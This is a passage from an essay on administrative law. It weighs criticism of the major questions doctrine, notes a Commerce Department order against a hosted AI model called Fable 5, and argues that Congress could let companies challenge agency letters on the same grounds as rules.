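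Critics also object that the limits are vague, which leaves the choice to judges. They can cite Schmoyer's finding that courts in the Fifth Circuit identified major questions far more often than courts in the Ninth. Defenders reply that judges have to interpret statutes anyway, and that otherwise officials would decide how much power they themselves have. This reply is a good defence of judicial review, but a weaker defence of a test that depends on how important a judge thinks a policy is.

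Courts could get most of the benefit of that test without using it. In *Learning Resources*, Kagan and two colleagues rejected the tariffs using ordinary statutory interpretation. The same method would have exposed the main weaknesses in the order against Fable 5, because Commerce's own regulations did not treat the use of a hosted model as an export.

Strict limits also do little about actions that courts can hardly review. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal went through public comment, and developers could have challenged a final rule under the Administrative Procedure Act. Lutnick's letter was far more drastic, but Congress had exempted it from that kind of review. If courts are strict about public rules but private letters are exempt from ordinary review, officials have a reason to use letters. Congress could remove that incentive by letting companies challenge the letters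 they receive on the same grounds as rules.
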